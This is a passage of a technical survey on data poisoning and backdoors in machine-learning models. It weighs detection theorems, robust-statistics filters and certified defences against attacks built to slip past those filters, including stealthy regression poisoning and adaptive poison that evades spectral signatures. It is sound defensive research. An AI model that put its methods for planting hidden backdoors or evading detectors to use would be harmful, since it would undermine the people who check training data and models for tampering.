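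The limit of 0.81 is also a weak basis for a detector. The theorem would hold if the sets overlapped 80% of the time with poison and 82% without it. A defender would need about 4,000 independent trials to tell those rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way.

The measured error rates were far better than this. The table gives results for ε = 0.1 on 500 triggered and 500 clean images not used in training.

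| Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 47.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Traffic signs | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.1% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 99.98% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

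The weakest attacks were the hardest to detect, as the first view predicts. But the poison rates understate how many different images were poisoned, because the researchers chose new ones on every pass through the data. A rate of 0.002% is one CIFAR-10 image per pass, but over 200 passes the network could train on 200 different poisoned images.

If the same error rates applied to the training images themselves, the test would be a useful filter. With 50,000 images and a poison rate of 0.1%, it would catch 49 of the 50 poisoned images and discard about 400 clean ones. The test also did fairly well against Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters some training images so that the model misclassifies one particular unaltered image. It missed 9% of these attacks and raised false alarms 3% of the time, although the attack succeeded in only 35% of the trials.

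But the defender in the backdoor experiments had a clean copy of the training set that the attacker had poisoned, and could have found the poison by comparing the two copies, or trained on the clean one. The test is meant for a source that was once clean and may have been tampered with since, such as a website that developers scrape every year. In that case, the new data would also differ from the old for reasons other than tampering, and the experiments don't show how many false alarms this would cause. Esfandiari and colleagues also don't know how much clean data the test needs.

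The test, like routine accuracy testing, can expose a backdoor only if some inputs carry the trigger. The defender could run it on the suspect training examples or on the inputs that users submit.

### Triggers that look natural

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats without changing the labels. A cat in a hat is unusual but possible, and "cat" is the correct label. Models trained on these images became more likely to classify other things in hats as cats.

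Some triggers exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to classify an image as "deer". From the dataset alone, a defender can't tell whether someone planted such a feature or it occurred naturally.

Clean reference data would help here, because a model trained on it wouldn't associate hats with cats. Comparing the two models would show that the data had changed, but not whether anyone had changed it on purpose. It also couldn't reveal a trigger already in the reference data.

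### Looking for the strongest feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* concludes that a defender without a reference has to assume something, and proposes to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is anything that an image either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the average output of a model on images with the feature when exactly k of its training examples have it, where a higher output means that the model favours the labelled class more strongly. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such example:

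$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

With a working backdoor, g is low with no poisoned examples and high with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, and according to the paper, there is then no reason for a detector to pick out the planted one.

To build a detector, the researchers trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From these they estimated how much each training example raises or lowers the output on every other example. Poisoned examples raise one another's outputs because each helps the network learn the trigger. The detector therefore searches for a group of examples that strongly raise one another's outputs, and removes the highest-scoring 10% of the dataset.

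The paper proves that the best-scoring group is exactly the poisoned set if the trigger is the strongest feature by a large enough margin and the estimates are accurate. But finding that group is NP-hard, so the researchers use an approximate search, which the proof doesn't cover.

The approximation worked well on eight attacks with poison rates from 1.5% to 10%. The defence raised the networks' accuracy on triggered images from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, and lowered their clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An older method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help a model to classify clean ones, did slightly better on six of the attacks. On one of the clean-label attacks, however, accuracy on triggered images reached only 71% with the older method and 72% with spectral signatures, compared with 85% with the new detector.

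The strongest-feature assumption initially failed on one attack because the attacker used a lot of poison. With 5% of the training set poisoned, a random half of the data contained more than enough poison to teach the trigger, so one more poisoned example made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The AUC for detecting poisoned examples by strength was only 0.61. It rose to 0.99 when the researchers trained on random 30% subsets instead. They recognized the failure because they knew which examples were poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes, training another 100,000 networks for each.

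This detector removes the top-scoring examples from any dataset, without determining whether the dataset is poisoned. On clean data, those could be the examples of a useful natural feature.

### A proof that no detector works against everything

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a stronger negative result. Their defender sees the whole training set and knows the exact probability of every possible clean example, far more than any real defender knows. The attacker draws poisoned examples from a second distribution, which the defender doesn't know. This distribution must be very different from the clean one, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β between them.

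If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for any detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than a coin flip. If there are |𝒳| possible examples, a detector can keep its error rate at or below α against every attack only if the number N of training examples satisfies

$$N+\frac{N^2}{L}\ge\beta|\mathcal X|-1,\qquad L=\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

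With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the formula gives at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ images for CIFAR-10 and 10⁹⁴² for handwritten digits. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, about 60 examples satisfy the formula, so the theorem doesn't rule out detection.

Such numbers can arise when clean images are drawn evenly from all possible arrangements of pixels and the attacker draws from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. The two distributions are very different, with a total variation distance of 0.999. But each poisoned image could also have come from the clean source, and because the secret set has no pattern, the poison only becomes detectable when images repeat, which practically never happens with so many possible images.

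Now suppose the defender knows the secret set and 0.1% of the training data is poisoned. Among 10,000 images, about ten would fall into the set by chance if the data were clean, and about twenty if it were poisoned. This difference is enough to detect the poisoning with an error rate of around 10%. Knowing the attack therefore reduces the data required from 10³⁶⁹⁷ images to about 10,000.

The secret set would make a useless backdoor, however. A model couldn't learn which new images belong to a set with no pattern, so the attacker would have no trigger that worked on new inputs. The theorem doesn't require the poison to affect the model. It rules out a detector that catches every possible contamination of the data, but not one that catches every working backdoor. Esfandiari and colleagues' theorem covers only attacks that change the model's answers, so the two theorems don't contradict each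 other.

Pichler and colleagues give one example of a working attack that evades a particular family of detectors. Each input is a point in the plane with one of two labels. The detector projects the points onto a line, reverses the sign for one of the labels, and checks whether the results follow the usual bell curve. An attacker who knows the line flips a point's label, which reverses the sign of its result, and then moves the point just far enough that the result fits the bell curve again. Poisoning half of 150 examples moved the classifier's decision boundary without the detector finding anything unusual. The example shows the danger of using a fixed detector that the attacker knows about. It doesn't show that this poison could evade every detector, since a different projection could have exposed the attack.

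### Spare capacity in the model

Whether a working backdoor can exist depends partly on the model. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies this for classification with two labels. It assumes that some rule available to the learner classifies all natural data correctly, and that the learner looks for a rule with no training errors.

In a small example, each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂. The correct label is "yes" when x₁ is positive and "no" when it is negative. In natural data, x₁ lies between −1 and 1, and x₂ is always zero. The learner answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, and natural data does not constrain w₂ because x₂ is always zero. The attacker takes inputs with negative x₁, sets x₂ to 1 and labels them "yes". The rule x₁ + 2x₂ > 0 now fits both the natural and the poisoned data. It gives the right answer on all natural data and answers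 "yes" whenever the attacker sets x₂ to 1. The corner pixel in *BadNets*, which was dark in every original digit, served the same purpose as x₂.

Manoj and Blum call this slack memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of separate sets of unnatural inputs to which the learner could assign any combination of labels without changing its answers on natural data. The capacity is at least d − s for a linear classifier with d input values, on data that varies in only s independent directions. If a set of 784-pixel digit images has 100 pixels that are always dark, the capacity is at least 100, and the attacker can plant 100 backdoors at once. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates these results.

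Their main theorem is that a backdoor is possible exactly when this capacity is at least 1, counting only sets of inputs that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce. The trigger must not change an input's correct label. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how complex the learner's rules are and how reliable the attacker wants the backdoor to be, but not on the amount of clean data, so the poison rate can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.

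If natural data filled the whole square of possible x₁ and x₂ values, any rule that used x₂ would misclassify some natural inputs. The capacity would be zero, and no backdoor could meet the theorem's conditions. But real models make some errors on their training data, so a backdoor that slightly reduces accuracy might still work without meeting those strict conditions.

The same theory gives a way to detect poison when the defender knows which triggers are possible. The defender looks for a rule that matches the label of every training example, even after any of those triggers is added. Such a rule exists on clean data because triggers don't change the correct label. In the example, "yes when x₁ is positive" works whether x₂ is 0 or 1. With enough poison in the data, no such rule exists, because clean examples with negative x₁ must stay "no" when the trigger is added, while poisoned examples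 with negative x₁ and the trigger are labeled "yes".

The defender therefore either finds a rule that resists the triggers or gets a large error, which reveals the poison. In Manoj and Blum's experiment on handwritten digits, the error did rise with the share of poisoned examples. But the guarantee requires the defender to know the set of possible triggers in advance and to find the best possible rule, which may take too much computation.

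Manoj and Blum also prove that, under similar assumptions, filtering out poison and learning safely despite it are nearly the same problem. Suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned, and a filter keeps almost all the clean examples while removing enough poison for some rule to fit the rest under every possible trigger. The defender can then learn a safe rule from what is left. Conversely, if at most a sixth of the data is poisoned, the defender can turn a learner that tolerates twice the actual share of poison into a filter. Intuitively, the defender uses the safe rule to find examples whose labels look wrong.

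In this setting, a developer who can tolerate poison can also filter it, so the third view is less of an alternative to detection than it seems. This equivalence is about how much data each task needs, and it extends to computing time only if the defender can find the best rule efficiently. The filter doesn't have to catch every poisoned example or show that an attack took place.

### Poison that is easy to learn

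"Unlearnable" data is a kind of indiscriminate poison that can be detected through the same property that makes it work. To protect their privacy, people slightly alter their photographs before posting them, so that a model trained on the altered versions fails on ordinary ones. The person training the model may not notice, because the model does well on validation images that carry the same alterations. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) shows that a very simple model can detect many of these datasets.

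In the clearest case, the protector adds the same faint random pattern to every image in a class and uses a different pattern for each class. A network can then get the training labels right by recognising the patterns and never has to learn what a frog looks like. But such a simple shortcut may also be available to a linear classifier, which normally does badly on photographs. If the pattern changes each of the d pixel values by η, up or down at random, Zhu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can label all N images in C classes correctly with probability at least

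$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\eta^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right)$$

The patterns match up over thousands of pixel values, while a photograph's chance resemblance to a random pattern mostly cancels out.

For CIFAR-10 and the usual change of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee separation with 95% probability, it would need changes about ten times larger. In practice, changes of 8/255 were enough for a linear classifier built from the patterns to label 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly.

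The first detector trains a linear or two-layer network on the suspect data and flags the dataset if training accuracy exceeds 70%. The two-layer network reached 57% on clean CIFAR-10 and at least 97% on six poisoned versions. The second detector adds a large constant to every pixel of the training images, which destroys most of their natural content but leaves the added patterns usable. A deep network trained on these images correctly classified at most 49% of clean validation images but at least 97% of poisoned ones.

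This kind of poison doesn't have to be linearly separable. With one attack, RobustEM, a linear classifier labeled only 78% of CIFAR-10 and 40% of CIFAR-100 correctly. The linear test missed the attack on CIFAR-100, but the two-layer network caught it on both datasets. Detection also became less reliable when only part of the data carried the patterns. The second detector flagged all five attacks that Zhu and colleagues tried at a poison rate of 60%, but only one of them at 20%. This drop matters little for unlearnable data, which they say works only when all the training images are altered.

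Randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the images during training hid the poison from the two-layer network almost completely. The network's accuracy on RobustEM data fell to 27.3%, compared with 27.4% on clean data. But the same changes made the poison much less harmful. A deep network trained on RobustEM images without these changes reached 25% accuracy on ordinary test images, while one trained with them reached 79%. An attacker therefore gains little from hiding the poison this way, at least with the attacks Zhu and colleagues tested.

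The 70% threshold depends on knowing how well a linear model classifies clean photographs, and Zhu and colleagues checked it on only three clean datasets. A linear model can classify handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, so the same test would wrongly flag a clean set of digits. The result is good evidence that some strong poisons are easy to detect, but it doesn't apply to backdoors, which usually affect only a small part of the data and leave the rest as hard to classify as before.

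### What a defender needs

Clean data alone doesn't guarantee detection, since the defender Pichler and colleagues study fails even with perfect knowledge of the clean distribution. They also show that clean samples are enough only if the possible sources and attacks belong to a limited family in which a detector can learn, from clean samples, to recognise data from elsewhere. Within such a family, a defender with enough clean samples can do almost as well as one who knows exactly how the attacker poisons the data.

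To guarantee detection, a defender needs both trustworthy clean data and a justified limit on what an attack can look like. The limit can be a list of possible triggers, as in Manoj and Blum's theorem, or a requirement that the attack strongly changes the model's answers, as in Esfandiari and colleagues' theorem. With the second kind of limit, the defender also needs to test inputs that carry the trigger. For photographs, any such limit is partly a guess because researchers have almost no formal description of how image datasets are distributed, as *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* points out.

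The developer also needs clean models to measure false alarms. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defences report results only for backdoored models. A developer whose models are mostly clean can't tell from those results how often a detector would lead him to discard a good one.

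## How much harm can a poison do if it must pass a filter?

A defender who can't guarantee detection of every poisoned point may still be able to protect a model if whatever passes the filter does little damage. Statisticians have studied how to limit the damage from bad data since the 1960s. The simplest case is estimating an average from data that includes some bad points.

### Moving an average

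Suppose the clean data consists of numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker supplies a share e of the dataset and puts all of it at distance t from the clean mean. The average of the whole dataset then moves by et, and its variance becomes

$$(1-e)+e(1-e)t^2\approx 1+et^2$$

The approximation holds when e is small and t is well above 1. Now suppose the defender rejects any dataset whose variance is more than v above normal. The attacker has to keep et² at or below v, so the shift is at most

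$$et=\sqrt{e\cdot et^2}\le\sqrt{ev}$$

With 1% poison and v = 0.1, the largest shift is about 0.03, and the poison lies about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. Poison further out would move the mean more but fail the check. Spreading the poison over several distances doesn't help the attacker, because it adds more variance for the same shift.

The first view's dilemma already appears here. At a fixed poison rate, doubling the shift quadruples the added variance. But the attacker can instead double the shift by using four times as much poison and placing each point half as far out, which adds no extra variance. With enough poison, the attack can't be detected from the variance. If a fifth of the data sits exactly one standard deviation to one side, the average moves by 0.2 and the variance falls from 1 to 0.96.

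### Why distance checks weaken in high dimension

The calculation changes a great deal when examples have many dimensions, and even a small CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each example has d independent values, all with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared distance from the centre then averages d, so an ordinary example lies about √d from the centre. For d = 3,072 that is about 55, and nearly all clean examples lie between 53 and 58.

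A distance filter has to accept points 55 units out, or it would discard the clean data. An attacker can therefore place all the poison 55 units out in the same direction. With 1% poison, the average moves by 0.55, compared with 0.03 in the one-dimensional example. In general, the shift is about e√d. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) points out that the average can be this far off even after the defender has removed every obvious outlier.

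Replacing the average with a median doesn't solve the problem. In one dimension, 1% poison moves the median by at most 0.013, however far away the poison is. But if we take the median of each of the 3,072 values separately, the attacker can push all of them by 0.013 at once, which moves the result by a distance of 0.7. Poison with a value of 1 in every position would do this, and it would lie exactly √d from the centre, about as far as an ordinary example. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) show in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that another common version of the median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can also be wrong by about e√d.

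The poison would still be easy to detect if the defender knew which direction to check. Along any one direction, clean examples almost never lie more than four units from the centre. If one percent of the examples are poison placed 55 units out, they raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 31.

One solution, described by Diakonikolas and Kane, is to take the median along a very large number of directions and then find a point that agrees with all of these medians as well as possible. The error is proportional to e and doesn't grow with d. But the number of directions grows exponentially with d, so the method would take too much computation to run on photographs.

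Diakonikolas and colleagues found a much faster way. Their filter calculates the direction in which the data varies most. If the variance there is close to what clean data would have, no small group of points can have moved the average far, so the defender can use that average. Otherwise, the filter removes points that lie far out in that direction and repeats. Each round removes some of the poison and almost none of the clean data, and the final error again doesn't depend on d. Tran and colleagues' backdoor detector, spectral signatures, looks for the same kind of direction in a network's features.

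According to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), a straightforward implementation of the first version of the filter removed no outliers in many realistic tests, and the method needed more samples than anyone could store. The paper adapts the filter to work with less data and under weaker assumptions, while keeping the error within a constant factor of the best possible.

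Even the best methods need a lot of data to get the error down to about e. The slow method that checks every direction needs on the order of d/e² examples, which is about 31 million for CIFAR-sized images and 1% poison, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. With 50,000 clean examples, chance alone would put their average about 0.25 from the true mean, so a poison that could move it by only 0.01 would hardly matter.

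A more serious problem is that the defender needs to know what clean data looks like to use these filters. Photographs, for example, vary widely in overall brightness but very little in some fine details. A defender who doesn't know how much clean data varies in a given direction can't tell how much of the variance comes from poison.

### Poison that no test can distinguish

Even a defender with unlimited data, unlimited computing time and a filter that checked everything could not prevent all harm, because two different clean sources, each mixed with its own poison, can produce the same dataset.

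Let P₁ and P₂ be two possible clean sources, and N₁ and N₂ the poisons that an attacker would add to each. The defender sees the same data in both cases if

$$(1-e)P_1+eN_1=(1-e)P_2+eN_2$$

Wherever P₂ produces an outcome more often than P₁, the poison N₁ has to make up the difference. If δ is the total variation distance between the two sources, these differences add up to (1 − e)δ of the dataset. The attacker has a share e to fill them with, so this works exactly when

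$$\delta\le\frac{e}{1-e}$$

With 1% poison, the limit is about 0.0101. An attacker who can also replace clean examples can do this for sources nearly twice as far apart.

For example, suppose many people have labelled the same ambiguous sentence as positive or negative, and 49.5% of the clean labels are positive. If the attacker adds 1% poison, all of it positive, the mixture is 50.005% positive. If instead 50.5% of the clean labels are positive and the 1% poison is almost all negative, the mixture can again be 50.005% positive. The defender can't tell which label most people chose, or even whether there was an attack, since honest labels could also split this way.

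But the attacker gains very little. The wrong label matches 49.5% of people's judgements, and the right one matches 50.5%. When two clean sources are hard to tell apart, the right answers for them are often similar too, and the harm can't exceed the difference between those answers.

The same argument limits how accurately anyone can estimate an average. Diakonikolas and Kane apply it to bell curves, where 1% poison can make two curves with variance 1 and means 0.025 apart indistinguishable. Any estimate the defender gives will be off by at least half that distance, about 0.013, for one of them. In one dimension, 1% poison can't move the median by more than this, so no method can give a better guarantee than the median. The poisoned points lie on average only about 1.3 standard deviations to one side, so very few of them would look unusual. With enough data the defender could see that the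 mixture isn't quite a bell curve, but couldn't tell from this which way the attacker had pushed it.

The unavoidable error grows when the defender knows less about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane give three cases, each up to a constant factor:

| What the defender knows about clean data | Smallest possible error | With e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A bell curve with known variance | e | 0.01 |
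| Extreme values as rare as in a bell curve | e√log(1/e) | 0.02 |
| Only a limit σ² on the variance | σ√e | 0.1σ |

In the last case, 1% of the data can be genuine and still lie ten standard deviations from the rest, and no amount of data is enough to tell whether those points are a rare group or poison.

This limit on harm is much less reassuring for rare inputs. Suppose the labelled sentence makes up only 0.5% of a larger dataset, and everyone agrees on its label. A source where everyone labels it positive is only 0.005 away from one where everyone labels it negative. With 1% poison, the average harm is therefore tiny, but the model may get that sentence completely wrong.

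Backdoors are worse still because a planted trigger can pass for a natural feature, as *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues. If 50 of 50,000 images carry a trigger and the label "airplane", a clean source in which the trigger pattern really indicates an airplane differs from one without the pattern by only about 0.001. This limits the harm on ordinary inputs, but the right answers for the two sources are completely different on inputs with the trigger, so a limit on average harm doesn't protect a model against backdoors.

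### Bounding the damage to a classifier

Developers usually want to train a classifier, and a bound on the average of the data doesn't tell them how many mistakes the classifier will make. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a way to estimate that number for indiscriminate poisoning. In their setting, the attacker knows the clean data and the defender's method, and adds poisoned examples to the n clean ones. The defender removes everything outside an allowed region F and trains a classifier on the rest.

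Let ε be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. For any model θ, the worst poison that can pass the filter is simply many copies of the one allowed example that θ handles worst. Since training looks for the model with the lowest total loss, the trained model's loss can't exceed

$$\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\right]$$

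where ℓ is the loss on one example. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean part can't exceed this either. Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any example the filter allows. With 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the bound is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08.

The calculation also produces an attack consisting of the worst allowed examples found along the way. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the bound permits, the defender knows that the bound is tight.

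Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the dataset is large enough for the loss on training data to match the loss on new data, and that removing outliers from the clean examples doesn't change the model much. Their method works only for convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, so it doesn't cover neural networks. Unlike the certificates from voting or smoothing, it also requires the clean data, so it can help choose a filter in advance but doesn't provide a guarantee for a deployed model.

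The researchers tested two filters together. One removes examples too far from the average of their class. The other draws a line between the two class averages and removes examples too far along it. At first, they gave the filters the true class averages, which no real defender would have. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and on photographs of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. The certified limits were 7% and 10%.

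The same filters did badly on IMDB reviews, where 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of words that are irrelevant to whether a review is positive. Each one gives the attacker another way to change an example without moving it outside the allowed region.

A real defender has to estimate the class averages from data that may contain poison. With up to 5% poison, this made little difference on the two image datasets. With 30%, the poison moved the averages so far that the filters let through examples that did much more harm, and the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish. A limit calculated with a perfect filter no longer applies when there is enough poison to shift the averages the filter uses.

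### Five common filters and 3% poison

Frederickson and colleagues found that attack points that avoided their outlier check did much less damage. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested whether this held for a more determined attacker. They searched for poisoned examples that would raise a linear classifier's error as much as possible while each example still passed a range of filters.

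They tried five filters, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5% of every class. Two came from the earlier paper. The others removed examples that a trained model fits badly, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples that don't fit the main patterns in the data. The attacker didn't know which filter the defender would use, so the poison had to get past all of them. The table shows the error with 3% poison when the defender uses whichever filter worked best.

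| Dataset | Numbers per example | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 784 | 1% | almost unchanged |
| Dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1% | 8% |
| Enron spam emails | 5,166 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 89,527 | 12% | 29% |

With 1% poison, the error was already 13% on the emails and 5% on the dogs and fish. The poison did the most harm on the two text datasets, which have the most numbers per example. This fits the calculation for averages, but the four datasets also differ in other ways, so we can't conclude from them that dimension is the cause.

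The result for dogs and fish looks worse than those in the earlier paper, where small amounts of poison did little harm. Stricter filtering may explain the difference. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrated their filters with limits at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each would discard about 30% of the genuine examples. A defender who can tolerate losing only 5% has to accept more extreme points.

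Without the check on distance from the class average, the attacker could have changed the model almost without limit. The check along the line between the averages lowered the error by a few more points. The nearest-neighbour check contributed almost nothing. It had worked perfectly in Frederickson and colleagues' first test, but it only finds isolated points, so it misses poisoned examples that are close together.

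Koh and colleagues also ran older attacks, designed without filters in mind, and the filters stopped them. This supports the first view when the attacker doesn't plan for a filter. But a defender who tests a filter only on such attacks will think it much safer than it is.

These experiments favored the attacker in some respects. The attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training method. When the defender trained with a different loss function or algorithm than the attacker expected, the attacks usually still worked, but the filter for badly fitting examples hindered all of them. The filters were also automatic, whereas a person reading the poisoned emails might have noticed that they made no sense.

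Unlike the spectral filter, the five filters don't check whether the data as a whole varies too much in some direction. The results are therefore strong evidence against judging examples mainly one at a time, but they don't show that the best methods from robust statistics would fail too.

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, could make a classifier more vulnerable to poisoning, because the classifier was less able to fit the few poisoned examples. A defender might expect the opposite, since regularisation reduces the influence of any single example. A more flexible model can probably fit the poisoned examples as exceptions without changing its other answers. Manoj and Blum found that this kind of flexibility makes backdoor attacks possible, so changing a model to resist one kind of poison may expose it to the other.

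### How much poison a broken model requires

Instead of starting with the poison, one can start with a broken model and calculate how much poison it would take to produce it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, do this using gradients, which describe how strongly the data pushes each of the model's weights during training. Training can settle on a target model w only if the push from the clean data and the push from the poison cancel out:

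$$g_{\text{clean}}(w)+\epsilon\,g_{\text{poison}}(w)=0$$

For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, there is a limit to how hard a poisoned example can push. If the model already classifies the example confidently, training has little reason to change anything. If the model's score for it is close to zero, the example has little leverage in the direction that matters. The largest possible push in that direction is about 0.28, wherever the example lies. The attacker therefore needs

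$$\epsilon\ge\tau=\frac{\langle w,\,g_{\text{clean}}(w)\rangle}{0.28}$$

The numerator measures how strongly the clean data pushes against the target model. If it is 0.028, the attacker needs at least 10 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, however they are chosen. A filter can raise this minimum but not lower it, because it leaves the attacker fewer examples to choose from.

The result is different for least-squares regression, which predicts a number and penalises the squared error. An example's push on the model grows with its error, so a single example with an extreme enough value can outweigh all the others. Without a filter or a limit on values, an attacker can reach any target model with arbitrarily little poison. A crude check on the range of values therefore makes more difference in regression than in classification.

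In Lu and colleagues' experiments, poisoning did substantial harm well below the threshold. These results don't support their description of the threshold as a sharp transition, with poisoning effective only above it, if "effective" means harmful. On handwritten digits, the target was a logistic regression model 71 points less accurate than the clean one. Its threshold was 1.15, or 115 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, yet 3% poison lowered accuracy by 23 points and 10% lowered it by 64.

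The formula they used for ten classes is also not a proven minimum. The version they can prove gives a threshold about a quarter as high, which is still well above 10%.

The threshold applies to one target model, and an attacker will usually settle for another that is nearly as harmful and needs much less poison. To limit the harm, a defender would have to find the lowest threshold among all models that do a given amount of damage, and nobody has calculated that for a realistic network.

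Poison also did substantial harm to neural networks. On CIFAR-10, adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data lowered a network's accuracy by 13.7 points from 95%, whereas one of the best earlier attacks lowered it by 5.5. This suggests that researchers have been underestimating the harm because their attacks weren't good enough. Adding as many poisoned examples as clean ones increased the drop in accuracy only to 18.3 points.

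For those figures, the attacker could use images with impossible pixel values, which the simplest filter would reject. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy logistic regression lost on the handwritten digits, starting from 92.4%. Sever is a version of the spectral filter that examines how each example would change the model. In these tests, it removed as many examples as the attacker had added.

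| Poisoned examples per 100 clean | Any pixel values | Any pixel values, after Sever | Valid pixel values | Valid pixel values, after Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.8 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 63.8 | 59.8 | 26.8 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 67.0 | 65.0 | 29.0 | 27.9 |

With 3% poison, requiring valid pixel values halved the harm, and so did Sever. But Sever did little against poison that already had valid values. Making the poison look more normal weakened it but didn't make it harmless. With ten poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, an attack that passed the range check still caused a 25-point loss after Sever was applied, which a developer would notice. The guarantees for spectral filters apply to data of a known shape, and this experiment shows that the filters may remove little when the poison doesn't stand out in the gradients.

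### More poison, each example weaker

The calculation for averages suggests that an attacker can make up for weaker poison by using more of it. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested this on models that predict a number, such as a loan's interest rate or a house price. Their attacker maximises

$$\alpha\,L-(1-\alpha)\,R$$

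L is the model's error on new data, and R is a penalty for how suspicious the poisoned examples look. R is low when the poisoned examples lie about as far from the clean model's predictions as ordinary examples do. This penalty is gradual, unlike the fixed distance limit that Frederickson and colleagues used. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with α = 0.1 the attacker cares mostly about stealth.

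Stealth reduced the damage. On undefended models, the error fell as α fell. But the attacker could compensate by poisoning more examples, and the stealthy attacks still caused significant errors. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider large amounts of poison realistic when the data comes from sensors. A company often buys all its sensors from one or two suppliers, so an attacker who can break into one sensor can break into many with little extra effort. This argument doesn't apply to an attacker who has to buy or write each poisoned example.

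Against the stealthiest attacks, most defences left linear models with a larger error than they would have had with no defence. One method, TRIM, repeatedly trains on the examples that the current model fits best. In a small artificial example, it rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones, because the poison lay closer to the line than some of the clean data. The model trained on the filtered data was further from the truth than one trained on everything. A filter always discards some genuine data, so it helps only if it removes enough poison to make up for that loss.

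Defences of this kind also fail when there is a lot of poison, even if it isn't stealthy. In another artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points at a poison rate of about 24%, even though it was given their exact number. By then the poison had pulled the model so far that the clean examples had the larger errors. The filters of Steinhardt and colleagues failed in much the same way when the poison moved the class averages.

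Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which takes the model's own uncertainty into account. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives both a prediction for each input and a variance:

$$\sigma_*^2=\frac1\beta+x_*^{\top}\Sigma\,x_*$$

The first term is the noise in the data, and the second is the uncertainty from the model's weights at the input x_*. BayesClean discards examples that lie too many standard deviations from the prediction. When poison is inconsistent with the clean data, the estimated noise increases and the accepted range widens. The filter then discards fewer genuine examples than a method that always removes a fixed number. It also doesn't need trusted data or an estimate of how many examples are poisoned.

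On four public datasets, BayesClean did about as well as other defences when there was little poison or the attack was aggressive. It did better than most of them once more than about 20–30% of the data was poisoned, including when the attacker tried to avoid detection. Another defence, DUTI, also did well on most of the datasets, but it needs a small set of trusted examples. Neural networks were harder to defend than linear models, and several defences made them worse.

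The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the model but not which defence the victim would use. The failure of the older defences is more striking because the attack wasn't designed to beat any of them in particular. It also means that BayesClean hasn't been tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker might try to use some of the poison to widen the accepted range, so that the rest could lie further out.

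## Can poisoned data alone plant a cryptographically hidden backdoor?

A better filter may catch a poison that gets past an existing one, but a cryptographically undetectable backdoor would escape every feasible test. Researchers have proved that such backdoors exist for some kinds of model. But in all of these proofs, the attacker controls the model's weights or the random numbers used in training, and a data poisoner controls neither.

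Goldwasser and colleagues, who gave the first proofs in 2022, doubted that poisoned data alone could plant a hidden backdoor, because they expected spectral signatures to expose the poison. That reason now looks weak, since Qi and colleagues' adaptive poison evades spectral signatures. A theorem from October 2026 gives a more general reason for doubt, though it covers less than its title suggests.

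### A backdoor with a signature check

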